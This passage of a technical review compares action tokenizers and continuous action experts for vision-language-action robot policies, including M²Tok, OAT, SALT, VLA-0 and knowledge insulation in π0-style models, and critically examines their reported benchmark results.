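A single latent vector has to describe both the arm's smooth path and the gripper's abrupt opening and closing. *M²Tok* (Xu, Liang et al., 2026) splits the vector into eight segments, called heads, and gives each its own codebook of 256 entries. This is meant to let different heads specialise in different parts of the movement. For robots with two arms, the same network encodes each arm separately, and the policy has to learn to coordinate them.

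Policies with a half-billion-parameter language model were trained on 12 tasks in RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots. They succeeded 51% of the time with M²Tok and 45% with VQ-VLA's tokenizer. When M²Tok's heads shared one codebook, success fell to 34%, and with only one head it fell to 22%.

The example with 16 combinations shows that residual codebooks multiply the number of combinations, as separate codebooks do, although Xu and colleagues argue that residual quantisation is limited by the size of its codebook. M²Tok's gain may come partly from using more tokens. Its policy took 50% longer per prediction than the one with VQ-VLA's tokenizer, which suggests that it generated more of them. The single-head version probably also had fewer tokens for each movement, so its collapse is weak evidence that the heads specialise.

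A fixed codebook can also produce more motions if the decoded motion depends on the robot's current position. *SA-VLA* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to compute a scaling factor for each dimension of the action from the robot's joint angles. The tokenizer divides the action by these factors before encoding it and multiplies by them after decoding. The same token might then mean a 20 mm step in open space and a 5 mm step close to a cup.

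In their headline comparison, on the same 12 RoboTwin tasks, their tokenizer with the robot's position scored 56%, against 29% for VQ-BeT, the best of the earlier tokenizers they tested. This overstates the importance of the robot's position, because their tokenizer reached 51% without it. The position added only 5 points when the policy generated tokens one at a time, and 13 points when it generated them all at once. The comparison also leaves out VQ-VLA's tokenizer, which scored 45% in the M²Tok experiments, where binning, FAST and VQ-BeT got the same scores as in this comparison.

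Later systems have adopted the idea anyway. The *HoloBrain-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a discrete version of the model that decodes its tokens into changes from the robot's current joint angles and positions, so the codebook can store reusable movements instead of a separate copy of each one for every starting point.

### Putting the coarse motion first

Xu and colleagues attribute M²Tok's success to its low reconstruction error, and in their experiments the tokenizers that reconstructed motion more accurately produced better policies. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026), a broader study of 22 learned tokenizers, contradicts them. It found that a policy needs reasonably accurate reconstruction, but that further accuracy did not predict success. Among residual and closely related tokenizers, the less accurate ones tended to do slightly better. The policy also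 has to be able to predict the tokens.

Ordered Action Tokenization (OAT) is designed to make prediction easier by putting the broad movement in the first token and details in later ones. Liu and colleagues use a transformer encoder that receives the 32 actions in a chunk along with eight register tokens, which are extra learned vectors used to summarise the chunk. The encoder keeps only the registers, and finite scalar quantisation with 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels turns each into one token.

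Causal attention and nested dropout put the registers in order. Causal attention lets each register draw on all the actions and on earlier registers, but not on later ones. During training, nested dropout picks a random number $K$ from one to eight for each chunk and masks all tokens after the $K$th, so the decoder must reconstruct the motion from the rest. The first token is always available, while the eighth is available only one time in eight if every $K$ is equally likely. The encoder therefore lowers its loss most by putting the most important information in the earliest tokens.

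The table gives the reconstruction error for one example chunk and the policy's success when the decoder uses only the first few tokens:

| Tokens decoded | Error on example chunk | LIBERO | RoboMimic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.592 | 11.7% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 0.446 | 39.8% | 52.5% |
| 4 | 0.038 | 46.4% | 65.3% |
| 8 | 0.009 | 56.3% | 73.1% |
| 8, without nested dropout | – | 35.2% | 61.1% |

On a real arm, a policy that used one or two tokens often brought a ball to the cup but failed to get it all the way in. With all eight tokens, it succeeded in 16 of 20 trials. A robot can also decode only part of the sequence, trading precision for speed.

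Removing nested dropout from OAT lowered success on all four benchmarks, by 21 points on LIBERO. Liu and colleagues conclude that ordering is critical. But OAT without nested dropout also did worse on every benchmark than QueST, which has no such ordering. QueST reached 48.2% on LIBERO with the same number of tokens and the same decoder. Nested dropout may therefore partly compensate for a weakness of the register encoder, and the benefit of ordering in general could be closer to the 8 points between OAT and QueST. The test also kept causal attention, so it doesn't completely isolate the effect of ordering.

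Codebook size involves a similar trade-off between describing motion accurately and making tokens easy to predict. On LIBERO, OAT's success rate rose from 29.2% with 240 codes to 53.5% with 512 and 56.3% with 1,000, then fell to 54.6% with 1,920 and 46.9% with 4,375. More codes describe motion more precisely, but each appears less often in the training data, and two nearly identical demonstrations are more likely to get different tokens.

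### Using the distances between codes

In a trained codebook, similar motions usually have nearby latent vectors. Most policies don't use this information because they receive only the indices. As with bins, they learn a separate classifier that treats all wrong tokens as equally wrong.

Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, reuse the codebook for prediction. Their policy outputs a point $u$ in the tokenizer's latent space and scores each token by its distance from that point:

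$$z_k = -\tau\,\|u-e_k\|^2$$

The scale $\tau$ is learned, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The training loss is still cross-entropy, but a policy that puts $u$ near the right entry now also gives that entry's neighbours some probability. When the policy picks a wrong token, the decoded motion is more likely to be close to the right one.

Chen and colleagues left the tokenizers unchanged, so reconstruction error can't explain the results. For vector quantisation with a separate codebook for each of eight tokens, the method raised success from 51.4% to 74.2% on LIBERO and from 53.0% to 93.0% on three RoboTwin tasks. These gains are larger than the differences between many competing tokenizers, and the researchers found that they did not come from more accurate token prediction. But for residual quantisation with one codebook shared by all the stages, the method lowered success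 on RoboTwin from 72.3% to 59.3%.

When the policy generates a token, M²Tok passes the token's codebook vector through a small network that converts it to the language model's format. The language model uses the result to predict the next token, instead of looking up a newly learned vector as it normally would. Without the codebook vectors as input, success fell from 51% to 42%.

A tokenizer can also learn to tolerate the policy's mistakes. In *Beyond Reconstruction*, Chen and colleagues show that policies routinely generate token sequences that never occurred in the encoded demonstrations, and ordinary training doesn't limit how far the resulting motion can be from the correct one. So they corrupt some tokens while training the tokenizer and train the decoder to recover the original motion. This and a change that makes the tokens easier to predict together raised success by an average of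 11.3 points across three simulated benchmarks.

Other tokenizers are designed to make the distances between codes more meaningful from the start. Lian and colleagues train theirs to preserve the physical order of neighbouring actions, and *Behavior-Aligned Action Tokenization for Robot Policy Learning* (2026) pulls the codes for similar movements together, even when the movements come from different tasks. ActionCodec brings the codes for overlapping chunks closer together and aligns them with images and language.

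### Tokens trained on language

The physical distance between two movements is a poor measure of how much their purposes differ. Pushing a can and reaching for it may follow nearly the same path and differ only in when the gripper closes. *Lost in Reconstruction* (Li, Jangir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information the recordings in BridgeV2 contain about the verb in the instruction. The motion added 0.059 bits to the information in the first and last camera images. This is a small amount, but bins, FAST and an ordinary VQ-VAE all lost some of the motion's information about the verb, and they generally lost more at stronger compression.

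Their tokenizer, SALT, tries to keep this information. It turns every eight time steps into seven tokens by residual quantisation, with 256 entries per codebook. During the tokenizer's training, a frozen pretrained language model receives the quantised vectors for a whole episode, in the positions where it would normally receive word vectors, and has to produce the written instruction. Its cross-entropy loss joins the usual ones:

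$$L = L_{\text{recon}} + L_{\text{VQ}} + \lambda L_{\text{align}}$$

The language model's weights don't change, so training can lower the last term only by changing the encoder and the codebooks. Codes for "flip" have to differ from codes for "put", even if mixing them would barely increase the reconstruction error. Li and colleagues then discard this language model and train the policy as usual.

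They compared SALT with the same tokenizer without the language loss and with a FAST vocabulary of 1,024 entries, at about seven tokens per eight steps each. All the policies were MiniVLA models trained on BridgeV2 and tested on four tasks in SimplerEnv:

| Tokenizer | Success | Reconstruction error | Verb score from tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 31.2% | 0.113 | 30.3 |
| VQ-VAE | 42.7% | 0.080 | 37.3 |
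| SALT | 71.9% | 0.088 | 39.1 |

The verb score measures how well a classifier can identify the verb from the tokens alone, with rare and common verbs weighted equally. The original continuous motion scores 53.0.

With 96 trials per policy, the 29-point gap between SALT and the VQ-VAE is very unlikely to be due to chance. The explanation in terms of verbs is less convincing, because SALT improved the verb score by only 1.8 points and three of the four test tasks use the verb "put". Moving an eggplant to a basket, for example, hardly requires a policy to distinguish "flip" from "turn". The language loss may help by grouping movements more consistently across episodes, which would make the tokens easier to predict from the image and instruction. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown how the effect works and that they tested only a small model in simulation. BridgeV2 also runs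 at 5 Hz, where FAST has the least redundancy to remove.

*X-Tokenizer* is a much larger attempt, trained on 2.4 million trajectories from 17 families of robot arm. It compresses 64 time steps into 16 latent vectors and encodes each with four residual codebooks. The X-Tokenizer team wanted the first codebook to carry the intention, such as moving to the cup, and the other three to carry corrections. Three additional objectives shape the codes:

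- Masked prediction hides some of the first-level tokens, and a small transformer has to recover them from the rest. This applies to the first codebook only.
- Contrastive alignment raises the similarity between a latent vector and the features that a frozen VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, computes for the same moment. It lowers the similarity with features from other moments. This happens before quantisation, so it affects the first codebook only indirectly, through which latent vectors end up close together.
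- Next-frame prediction requires the quantised vectors to predict the VLM's features for the image just after the chunk.

The first codebook came to resemble a natural vocabulary, with a few very common codes and many rare ones, while the later codebooks used their entries more evenly. The tokens are only training targets, and a separate flow-matching network moves the robot. The table compares otherwise identical policies on seven real tasks, with ten trials each and partial credit for completed stages. The question score measures how well the policies point to objects in images.

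| Training tokens | Reconstruction error | Pointing questions | Robot tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAST | 0.0145 | 75.7% | 73.0% |
| Four residual codebooks only | 0.0082 | 79.4% | 69.1% |
| X-Tokenizer | 0.0169 | 85.9% | 77.4% |

The robot policy performed best with the least accurate tokenizer and worst with the most accurate one. When the team removed the two objectives that involve the VLM, the error returned to about 0.008, so those objectives account for nearly all the lost precision. The lead over FAST on the robot is only 4.4 points, and some of that may be luck, since each policy had only 70 trials. The same company, X Square Robot, also replaced FAST with a vision-aligned residual tokenizer in the model described in the *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026).

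### Whether alignment narrows the gap to text

X-Tokenizer tested the connection between its codes and the VLM by feeding the VLM's features to the action tokenizer in place of the encoded motion. The decoded movements pointed in roughly the right direction, with a cosine similarity to the real ones of 0.85 to 0.95, compared with about 0.99 for encoded motion. The size of the movements was less accurate, especially for plugging things in and pressing buttons. Aligned codes therefore match something a VLM already represents, at least the broad direction of a movement.

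Results on the pointing questions suggest that alignment also protects the backbone during robot training. But pointing at objects is one narrow skill, and neither team ran the broad question-answering tests on which OpenVLA scored zero. Residual codebooks without alignment also accounted for 3.7 of the 10.2 points gained over FAST.

Alignment also doesn't make the symbols themselves familiar. A VLM has never seen token 821 used for a movement, so action tokens start out equally improbable whether or not the tokenizer learned from language. Alignment can reduce how much the model must learn afterwards. If one code covers most "flip" movements, the policy has a simpler rule to learn than if they are spread over dozens of mixed codes. The vectors that the policy learned for SALT's action tokens contained more information about verbs than those learned for the plain VQ-VAE's tokens, with a score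 of 43.7 compared with 38.3.

Li and colleagues lost part of the benefit by starting these vectors from scratch. SALT's codebook vectors work as input to a frozen language model, and M²Tok shows that a policy can take codebook vectors as input. Combining the two would let the backbone start with action symbols it can partly interpret, but neither team tried this.

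## Writing actions as ordinary text

Even a codebook trained on language represents movement with symbols the backbone has never seen used that way. An alternative is to have the model write its motor commands in words and digits it already knows. This targets the representational shift but makes the output longer. Two systems from autumn 2025 tried it in different ways. VLM2VLA, from Hancock and colleagues, puts the numbers inside a written plan and changes the backbone as little as possible. VLA-0, from Goyal and colleagues, outputs only integers and retrains the whole network.

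### How long a written chunk is

VLA-0 rescales every number in a command to an integer, usually between 0 and 1,000, and separates the integers with spaces. One time step for a seven-number arm might read "512 498 430 500 500 503 1000", where 500 stands for no movement and the last number keeps the gripper open. VLA-0's backbone, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, uses one token for each digit and one for each space, so this step's 22 digits and 6 spaces take 28 tokens. Ten such steps take 289 tokens, compared with 70 for binning. One second of shirt folding with two arms at 50 Hz would take about 2,800 tokens, compared with 53 for FAST.

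Digits also represent distance poorly. The integers 499 and 500 are neighbouring commands but share no digits, and the loss scores each digit separately. However, the model has learned from text that the two numbers are close.

### Robot recordings as written plans

Hancock and colleagues wanted robot training to look like the question answering a VLM already does. They had Gemini, Google's VLM, divide each BridgeV2 recording into steps and label each step with a subtask and a motion plan in words. The recorded commands follow these labels as a list of decimals. The labelling cost about $900. In a recording of a robot opening a silver pot, the first subtask is "Move to Lid Handle", and the plan is to go mainly backward, right and down. Nine rows of numbers follow, such as [−0.018, −0.006, −0.005, 1.0]. Each row gives the movement in metres along three axes and the state of the gripper.

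A model trained on the raw rows often wrote a sensible plan and then commands that hardly moved the arm, a failure that resembles that of binned policies that stand still. The team therefore merged consecutive rows into larger movements, using a threshold of 2.5 centimetres along one axis, so that ten rows for grasping a yellow pepper became four. This merging is a crude form of compression, so VLM2VLA also reduces the statistical shift somewhat, but it loses the original timing.

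Training used LoRA on the attention and feed-forward layers of Gemma-3-12B, for one pass over the data. On the robot, the model lists all the subtasks after the first image, then writes a plan and a chunk of commands for the current subtask. After the arm carries out each chunk, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the images from before and after and decides whether to repeat the subtask or go on to the next.

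The team ran more than 800 trials on a real arm in a toy kitchen, with 30 trials per task for each model and 90 for the task with foreign-language instructions. On the two tasks that BridgeV2 covers, picking up a carrot and putting it on a plate, OpenVLA, which had trained on far more robot data, did best, and VLM2VLA came close. When the instruction was to put an eggplant in a pan and then lift a fish, OpenVLA often moved the eggplant without attempting to lift the fish, while VLM2VLA completed the task more often.

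The gap widened on tasks outside the robot data. VLM2VLA did much better than OpenVLA and ECoT when the instruction to pick up the carrot was in Spanish, Mandarin or Hindi, and its plans sometimes contained "gajar", the Hindi word for carrot. In the hardest test, the robot had to pick up the object above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a Pokémon character. VLM2VLA succeeded 60% of the time, while neither OpenVLA nor ECoT succeeded consistently.

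These comparisons are poor evidence that text actions themselves help, because VLM2VLA also has a larger, newer backbone and a powerful outside model that checks its work.

### What the placeholder digits cost

The version that writes Gemma's ten least likely tokens in place of digits is a much better test. In question answering, the swap hardly changed how much the model forgot, so LoRA explains most of the retention. But on the robot, the version with unlikely tokens did worse on every task. The difference was small for simple pick-ups and grew as the tasks became harder. On the Ash Ketchum task, it succeeded 30% of the time, half as often as the version with ordinary digits.

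With 30 trials each, that is 9 successes against 18, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in 25. The difference is in the same direction on all five tasks, which makes chance a less likely explanation, so familiar symbols seem to help a model use its existing knowledge when it moves the arm.

It is less clear how writing actions as ordinary text helps. The placeholder model also had trouble identifying the right object in its written plan when the instruction was in another language, even though both versions write their plans in ordinary words. So the problem can't only be in converting a good plan into unfamiliar digits. Training on the placeholders may have impaired an ability that the question-answering tests don't measure.

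The test may also exaggerate the handicap. Hancock and colleagues used LoRA to adapt the layers that process tokens, but they do not list the token vectors among the parts they trained. The placeholders apparently kept the nearly meaningless vectors they had after pretraining, which full training of a VLA would update. A longer run might also have narrowed the gap.

The placeholders encode decimal text in the same number of tokens, so the comparison isolates the effect of familiarity. It doesn't show whether text works better than bins, FAST or a learned codebook.

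VLM2VLA is far from practical. It commands only translation and the gripper, so it can't pour from a jug or turn a key. It took a median of 6.1 seconds to write one plan and chunk on an A100, not counting the verifier. The team tried training Gemma as the verifier, but its judgements were unreliable.

### Integers and a lot of training

VLA-0's prompt contains the number of time steps, the number of dimensions, the largest allowed integer and an instruction to output only the numbers. The method uses no subtasks, plan or verifier. Goyal and colleagues trained all the parameters of Qwen2.5-VL-3B on the LIBERO demonstrations and reached a success rate of 94.7%. The best of the other models without large-scale robot pretraining, a version of π0.5, scored 93.3%. OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with continuous outputs, reached 97.1% with robot pretraining, and most of its lead over VLA-0 came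 from the Long suite.

VLA-0 also worked on a real SO-100 arm, with 100 demonstrations for each of four tasks, such as pushing an apple. Its average success rate was 12.5 percentage points higher than that of SmolVLA, a small VLA pretrained on a large set of recordings from the same type of robot.

Part of the LIBERO score comes from averaging. The policy writes a new eight-step chunk at every time step, so it has up to eight predictions for the current step, and the robot executes their mean. Goyal and colleagues report a gain of 2 points, although the scores they list, 94.7% with averaging and 92.0% without, differ by 2.7. They left averaging out on the real arm because it would have required running eight copies of the model at once. Even without it, the robot received only four actions per second, which at about 28 tokens per action requires the model to write more than 100 tokens per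 second.

The score also took a lot of training, with the original run lasting 64 epochs. In *CLAP*, Ishitoya, Siburian and colleagues (2026) retrained VLA-0 on newer Qwen3.5 backbones with eight passes over the data, and it reached only 76.1% with 0.8 billion parameters and 75.9% with 2 billion. They also noticed that in VLA-0's code each of the eight processors goes through the full dataset, so one "epoch" is really eight passes and the original model may have gone through its data far more than 64 times. The backbones differ, so the number of passes may not explain the whole gap, but if the redundancy argument is right, a model should learn plain integers slowly.

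The rerun also comes close to the missing experiment on forgetting, because VLA-0 writes actions in familiar symbols, but all its parameters are trained only on robot data. Ishitoya and colleagues gave the 2-billion-parameter version 256 images with ordinary questions and compared its next-token probabilities with those of the original VLM. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, averaged 0.651, where 0.693 would mean no overlap. Its predictions had shifted heavily towards digits, even though the questions didn't ask for actions.

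Writing actions as ordinary digits evidently did not protect the backbone from damage by full training on narrow data. This is consistent with the view that narrow data and full training cause most of the damage. But the researchers did not score the answers, so we don't know how much knowledge the backbone retains that its tendency to write digits hides.

### Hiding digits to prevent copying

Suppose one number in a command goes 430, 437, 444 over three time steps. During training, the model predicts 444 with the recorded 430 and 437 already in its context, fourteen and seven numbers back. It can continue the pattern without using the camera image.

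With VLA-0's masking, the context might instead contain "4?0" and "?3?", while the correct answer is still 444. The earlier numbers no longer determine the answer, so the model gains more from using the image. VLA-0 hides different characters from one example to the next, which stops the model from relying on any particular digit, and it hides none when the model is controlling the robot.

In VLA-0, masking raised success by 1.2 points. When Ishitoya and colleagues added it to their own models, which write a short description before the integers, success fell by 3.9 points at 0.8 billion parameters and 1.7 at 2 billion, but rose by 3.2 at 4 billion. These differences are small and vary in direction, so they could partly be noise between training runs.

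Masking matters far more when the prompt contains something else to copy. *ICI-VLA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds on VLA-0's format and adds three short demonstrations to the prompt, retrieved from a library for their resemblance to the current situation. The demonstrations are meant to let the policy adapt to a task without further training.

| Success rate | LIBERO | RoboTwin 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
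| VLA-0, no demonstrations | 94.5% | 34.6% |
| Demonstrations, no masking | 71.5% | 10.7% |
| Demonstrations and masking | 97.7% | 60.4% |

The last two rows come from otherwise identical policies. Without masking, the demonstrations apparently hurt performance more than they helped. A model can match the digits it has written so far to those in a demonstration and copy what follows, even if the cup is now in a different place. Masking hides some of those digits during training, which makes the match harder to find. This explanation fits the results, but Yang and colleagues note that their experiment doesn't prove that this shortcut caused every failure.

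They also tested VLA-0 on a real two-armed robot, in 1,000 trials of grasping, sorting and placing objects in drawers. It succeeded 63.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for π0 and 83.2% for their own system. Text can therefore control two arms nearly as well as flow matching on tasks like these, which are slower and more forgiving than folding a shirt.

### A description before the numbers

VLM2VLA's motion plan can also be useful without the rest of the system. In their work on scale discrepancies between robots, Zhang and colleagues used fixed rules to derive the short phrases that their model writes before its binned tokens. The rules check short, medium and long time windows and count a movement only if it exceeds a threshold, which rises with speed to filter out jitter. The resulting phrases agreed with human labels 86% of the time, compared with 58% for simpler fixed thresholds.

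The phrases contain directions but no distances, so the same phrase fits robots that move in steps of different sizes. This made the phrases better for pretraining. The researchers pretrained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 12,000 trajectories from other datasets, then fine-tuned it on LIBERO. Pretraining on the phrases raised success from 74.5% to 78.1%. For a model that never used phrases, pretraining on binned actions lowered success from 72.0% to 71.2%. The two smaller models gained only about one point from the phrases.

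Writing a phrase that describes the intended movement helped mainly in the Goal suite, where the largest pretrained model scored 82.2% with phrases and 70.2% without. In that suite, the scene stays the same and only the instruction determines the task, so the phrase may strengthen the instruction's influence.

Ishitoya and colleagues added distances and angles to the description and put it before VLA-0's integers, as in "move forward 3 cm, tilt right 1 degree, close gripper". A template computes the description from the whole chunk, so it needs no human or Gemini labels. They also tested what part of the description matters, using the same 2-billion-parameter backbone and the same amount of training:

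| What the model writes | LIBERO average | Long suite |
|---|---|---|
| Integers only | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| Decimal numbers only | 81.1% | 70.8% |
| Random words, then integers | 79.0% | 67.0% |
| Total movement per axis as numbers, then integers | 88.7% | 74.4% |
| Description in words, then integers | 90.8% | 82.0% |

In the researchers' own controls, writing the totals as bare numbers yields 12.8 of the 14.9 points gained. Using words adds the other 2.1, though it adds considerably more on long tasks. Language therefore plays a smaller part than the researchers suggest when they attribute the gain to meaning expressed in natural language.

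The summary probably helps for the same reason as coarse-first tokenizers, which is that the model has to predict the total movement from the image before there is any earlier command to copy. When commands are changes in position, the total movement over a chunk is proportional to $C_0$, the first coefficient that FAST writes for each dimension. Once the model has written "forward 3 cm", it only has to divide those three centimetres among the time steps when it writes the integers.

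On a real robot arm, with 120 demonstrations, the description raised success from 3 to 12 of 20 trials, and from 1 to 12 when unfamiliar objects were added to the table. The method does not ensure that the integers match the description, and the researchers did not check how often they do.

Several members of the VLM2VLA team have since dropped the written numbers for each time step. In *LAP*, Zha, Hancock and colleagues (2026) train the backbone to write one short description per chunk, such as "move forward 5 cm", while a separate action expert learns the continuous commands. Only the expert runs during control, at 25 Hz, compared with the 0.2 Hz they report for VLM2VLA. On robots absent from its training data, the model succeeded without fine-tuning in more than half of the trials on average, about twice the rate of the best earlier VLAs. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that descriptions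 of motion transfer between robots better than binned commands do.

### Familiar digits with an unknown meaning

If a VLM lacked only the right vocabulary, it should be able to control a robot with no robot training. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (Yi, Zhang et al., 2026) tests this with Qwen-3.8-27B. The model writes a direction, a distance in centimetres, a rotation in degrees and a gripper opening, all as signed decimals. The software then moves the arm, takes new images and prompts the model again.

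To help the model interpret its own numbers, the software also draws the axes of the hand's coordinate system onto the image from the wrist camera, and a depth sensor supplies the distance to the surface in front of the hand. With both aids, the model succeeded in 79.4% of trials across six simple tasks, including closing a laptop and picking up a block. It folded a towel in only a third of its attempts. π0.5 needed about 30 demonstrations per task to reach a similar average. When the researchers changed the objects' positions, orientations and colours, the untrained model still scored 77.3%, while π0.5, fine-tuned on 50 demonstrations per task, fell from 96.7% to 40.2%.

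The untrained model generally failed at harder tasks, such as opening a laptop or hanging a cup on a peg. After LoRA fine-tuning in the same text format, it averaged 67% success on six of these tasks, close to π0-FAST's 70%. The model also depended on reasoning at length before each command, and its success on the simple tasks dropped to 11.7% without it.

Removing either the drawn axes or the depth information reduced success to zero on every task. The digits were still familiar, but the model could no longer determine which way a positive number would move the hand in the image, or how many centimetres away the block was. A text action can therefore use only common tokens and still have a meaning that the model must learn from demonstrations. Keeping the vocabulary removes only part of the representational shift. The rest comes from the axes, units and camera geometry that most robot datasets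 leave unstated.

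## Training on discrete tokens while acting through continuous outputs

A robot policy can also output real numbers without changing the vocabulary. π0 does this with an action expert, a small network attached to the backbone, which avoids rounding errors and long strings of tokens. The distribution shift remains, because the backbone has to supply the expert with information that predicting text did not require. Several developers have therefore returned to training the backbone on action tokens, while the expert alone moves the robot.

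### From noise to a motion

Black and colleagues added an expert with 300 million parameters to PaliGemma, a VLM with 3 billion. The two networks are connected in the attention layers, where each position in the sequence has a query, a key and a value. The layer compares one position's query with the keys of other positions, and the closer the match, the more of the other position's value it passes on. The expert has its own weights, but its queries can also match PaliGemma's keys, which is how it receives information about the images and the instruction.

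Flow matching trains the expert to turn random numbers into an action chunk. For each recorded chunk $a$, which has 50 time steps in π0, the training code draws Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, picks a number $\tau$ between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

$$a^\tau = \tau a + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

At $\tau=0$ the mixture is pure noise, and at $\tau=1$ it is the recorded motion. The expert receives the mixture, $\tau$ and the observation $o$, and has to output the direction from the noise to the motion:

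$$L_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\| v(a^\tau,\tau,o) - (a-\epsilon) \right\|^2\right]$$

Hancock, Li and colleagues write the target this way in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (2026). Black and colleagues print it with the opposite sign, which is inconsistent with their own rule for generating a motion. Black and colleagues also favour noisy mixtures in training, with $\tau$ averaging about 0.4, because a mixture with $\tau$ near 1 already contains most of the answer.

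On the robot, the expert starts from fresh noise and takes ten steps of size $\delta = 0.1$:

$$a^{\tau+\delta} = a^\tau + \delta\, v(a^\tau,\tau,o)$$

The backbone processes the images and the instruction once. The software stores the backbone's keys and values, so only the small expert has to run ten times.

In the earlier example, with routes 30 mm to either side of a cup, squared error made a simple continuous policy steer into the cup. Flow matching also uses a squared error but avoids this, because the expert sees the noised motion as well. Suppose one unit on the action scale stands for 40 mm, and the noise happens to start 20 mm to the right. A perfectly trained expert would then produce these values:

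| $\tau$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millimetres to the right | 20 | 16.1 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 30 |

At first the input is pure noise and contains no information about the route, so the best guess is the average of the two routes, and the value drifts towards the cup. By $\tau=0.6$, a value of 12.4 mm has about an 85% probability of having come from a demonstration that went right, so the best guess shifts to the right, and the last steps move the value that way. Noise that starts on the left ends 30 mm to the left, so the expert can produce either route.

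The expert also produces all 50 commands together instead of predicting each one from clean earlier commands, so it cannot take the shortcut of copying the previous one.

### Why the shift remains

PaliGemma learned its keys and values for answering questions about images. To open a drawer, an action expert needs other information from them, such as the handle's exact position relative to the robot's fingers. In π0, the backbone can learn to provide this information only from gradients that pass back through the expert, whose weights start out random.

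The expert's random initial weights can determine which way training first changes the backbone. Suppose the backbone produces a single feature $k=1$, the expert multiplies it by a weight $w$, and the correct output is 0.3. The gradient of the squared error with respect to $k$ is $2w(wk-0.3)$. If $w$ starts at 0.1, the gradient is −0.04 and training raises $k$. If $w$ starts at −0.1, the gradient is 0.08 and training lowers $k$, even though the demonstration is the same. The expert's gradients become useful as its weights improve, but by then the backbone may have lost some of what it had learned.

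In π0, the pretrained backbone seems to have become less responsive to instructions. Physical Intelligence shows a robot that is told to put a spoon in the dish container but, with a plain action expert, grasps a piece of rubbish instead. The company hypothesizes that the expert's gradients disrupt language processing, so the policy learns other correlations first. A robot usually picks up any rubbish on the table eventually, so a policy can do fairly well in training without using the instruction.

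Freezing the backbone would prevent this damage, but it would also prevent the backbone from learning anything about control. In *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025) tested a frozen backbone on shirt folding, and its success rate was 0%. This is consistent with *VLM4VLA*, where freezing the vision encoder alone greatly reduced performance.

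### Tokens first, expert later

π0.5, which Physical Intelligence presented in April 2025, gets the backbone ready before it meets the expert. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, first trained the VLM for 280,000 steps without any expert. It learned to predict FAST tokens, answers to questions about web images, and short descriptions of the next subtask, such as "pick up the pillow". Then they added an expert with random weights and trained for another 80,000 steps on both kinds of loss, giving the flow loss a weight of 10. On the robot, the model writes a subtask in words, and the expert then generates the motion in ten steps.

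The team tested π0.5 in three real homes not in its training data, on tasks such as putting dishes in a sink or laundry in a basket, and it succeeded consistently. In mock homes, it did much better than π0. It also beat a version of π0 trained on both FAST tokens and continuous actions, but using only robot data without subtask labels, so the other data contributed to the improvement along with the tokens. Removing only the web data did not significantly change performance on household tasks, but it made the robot worse at picking out objects from unfamiliar categories.

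The second stage reduces the problem of random gradients but doesn't remove it. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* describes π0.5's backbone and expert as fine-tuned jointly, as in π0, but Hancock and colleagues list π0.5 among the models that block the expert's gradients.

### Knowledge insulation

Driess and colleagues merged the two stages into one and did block the gradients. They call the method knowledge insulation. The backbone learns from FAST tokens and image-and-text data, the expert learns from continuous actions, and both train at the same time. With the sign convention above, the combined loss is

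$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{j} M^{\text{tok}}_j \log p_\theta(y_{j+1}\mid x_{1:j}) \;+\; \alpha\, M^{\text{act}} \left\| v(a^\tau,\tau,o)-(a-\epsilon)\right\|^2\right]$$

The first term is the usual cross-entropy loss for predicting the next token $y_{j+1}$, which can be a word or a FAST token, from the inputs so far, $x_{1:j}$. The masks $M^{\text{tok}}$ and $M^{\text{act}}$ switch each term on or off. For instance, a captioned photograph has no robot action, so its $M^{\text{act}}$ is zero.

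The change that gives the method its name is in attention. Write $b$ for the backbone and $e$ for the expert, and $Q$, $K$ and $V$ for queries, keys and values. The backbone's positions read only each other:

$$P_{bb} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(Q_bK_b^\top + A_b\right), \qquad E_b = P_{bb}V_b$$

The expert's positions read both networks, but through the stop-gradient operator, sg, which also appears in the training of learned codebooks:

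$$[P_{eb},\,P_{ee}] = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\left[\,Q_e\,\mathrm{sg}(K_b)^\top,\; Q_eK_e^\top\right] + A_e\right)$$

$$E_e = P_{eb}\,\mathrm{sg}(V_b) + P_{ee}V_e$$

Each $P$ holds the attention weights, each $E$ is the layer's output, and $A$ is a mask that is zero where one position may attend to another and minus infinity elsewhere. Since sg leaves its input unchanged, the expert receives the same information as before. Only the backward pass differs, as *FineART* (2026) shows layer by layer. In the small example, the gradient for $w$ stays the same and the gradient for $k$ becomes zero, so the expert adapts to the backbone but can't cause random updates to it.

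The mask also keeps the FAST tokens and the expert from reading each other. Both encode the same motion, so an expert that could read the tokens during training might simply decode them, but it would not have them on the robot. HybridVLA, an earlier model, also trained on tokens and continuous actions together, but its tokens could read the noised actions. When Driess and colleagues retrained a slightly modified version on their own data, it did badly at putting objects in a drawer, and they suspect this leak was the cause.

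Driess and colleagues point out that blocking the gradients makes sense only if the backbone learns to predict actions in some other way. Otherwise, the backbone would be no better for control than a frozen one. Blocking the gradients also removes the need to tune $\alpha$, which they set to 1, because the two losses now train separate weights.

### What the experiments found

Driess and colleagues tested mostly on real robots, with ten trials per task for each policy. The largest effect was faster training. A general model trained on 12 robot configurations reached a given level of performance at table bussing with 7.5 times fewer training steps than π0. Computing both losses adds about 20% to the training computation. If that applies to every step, the new model needs about a sixth of the computation π0 needs to reach the same level.

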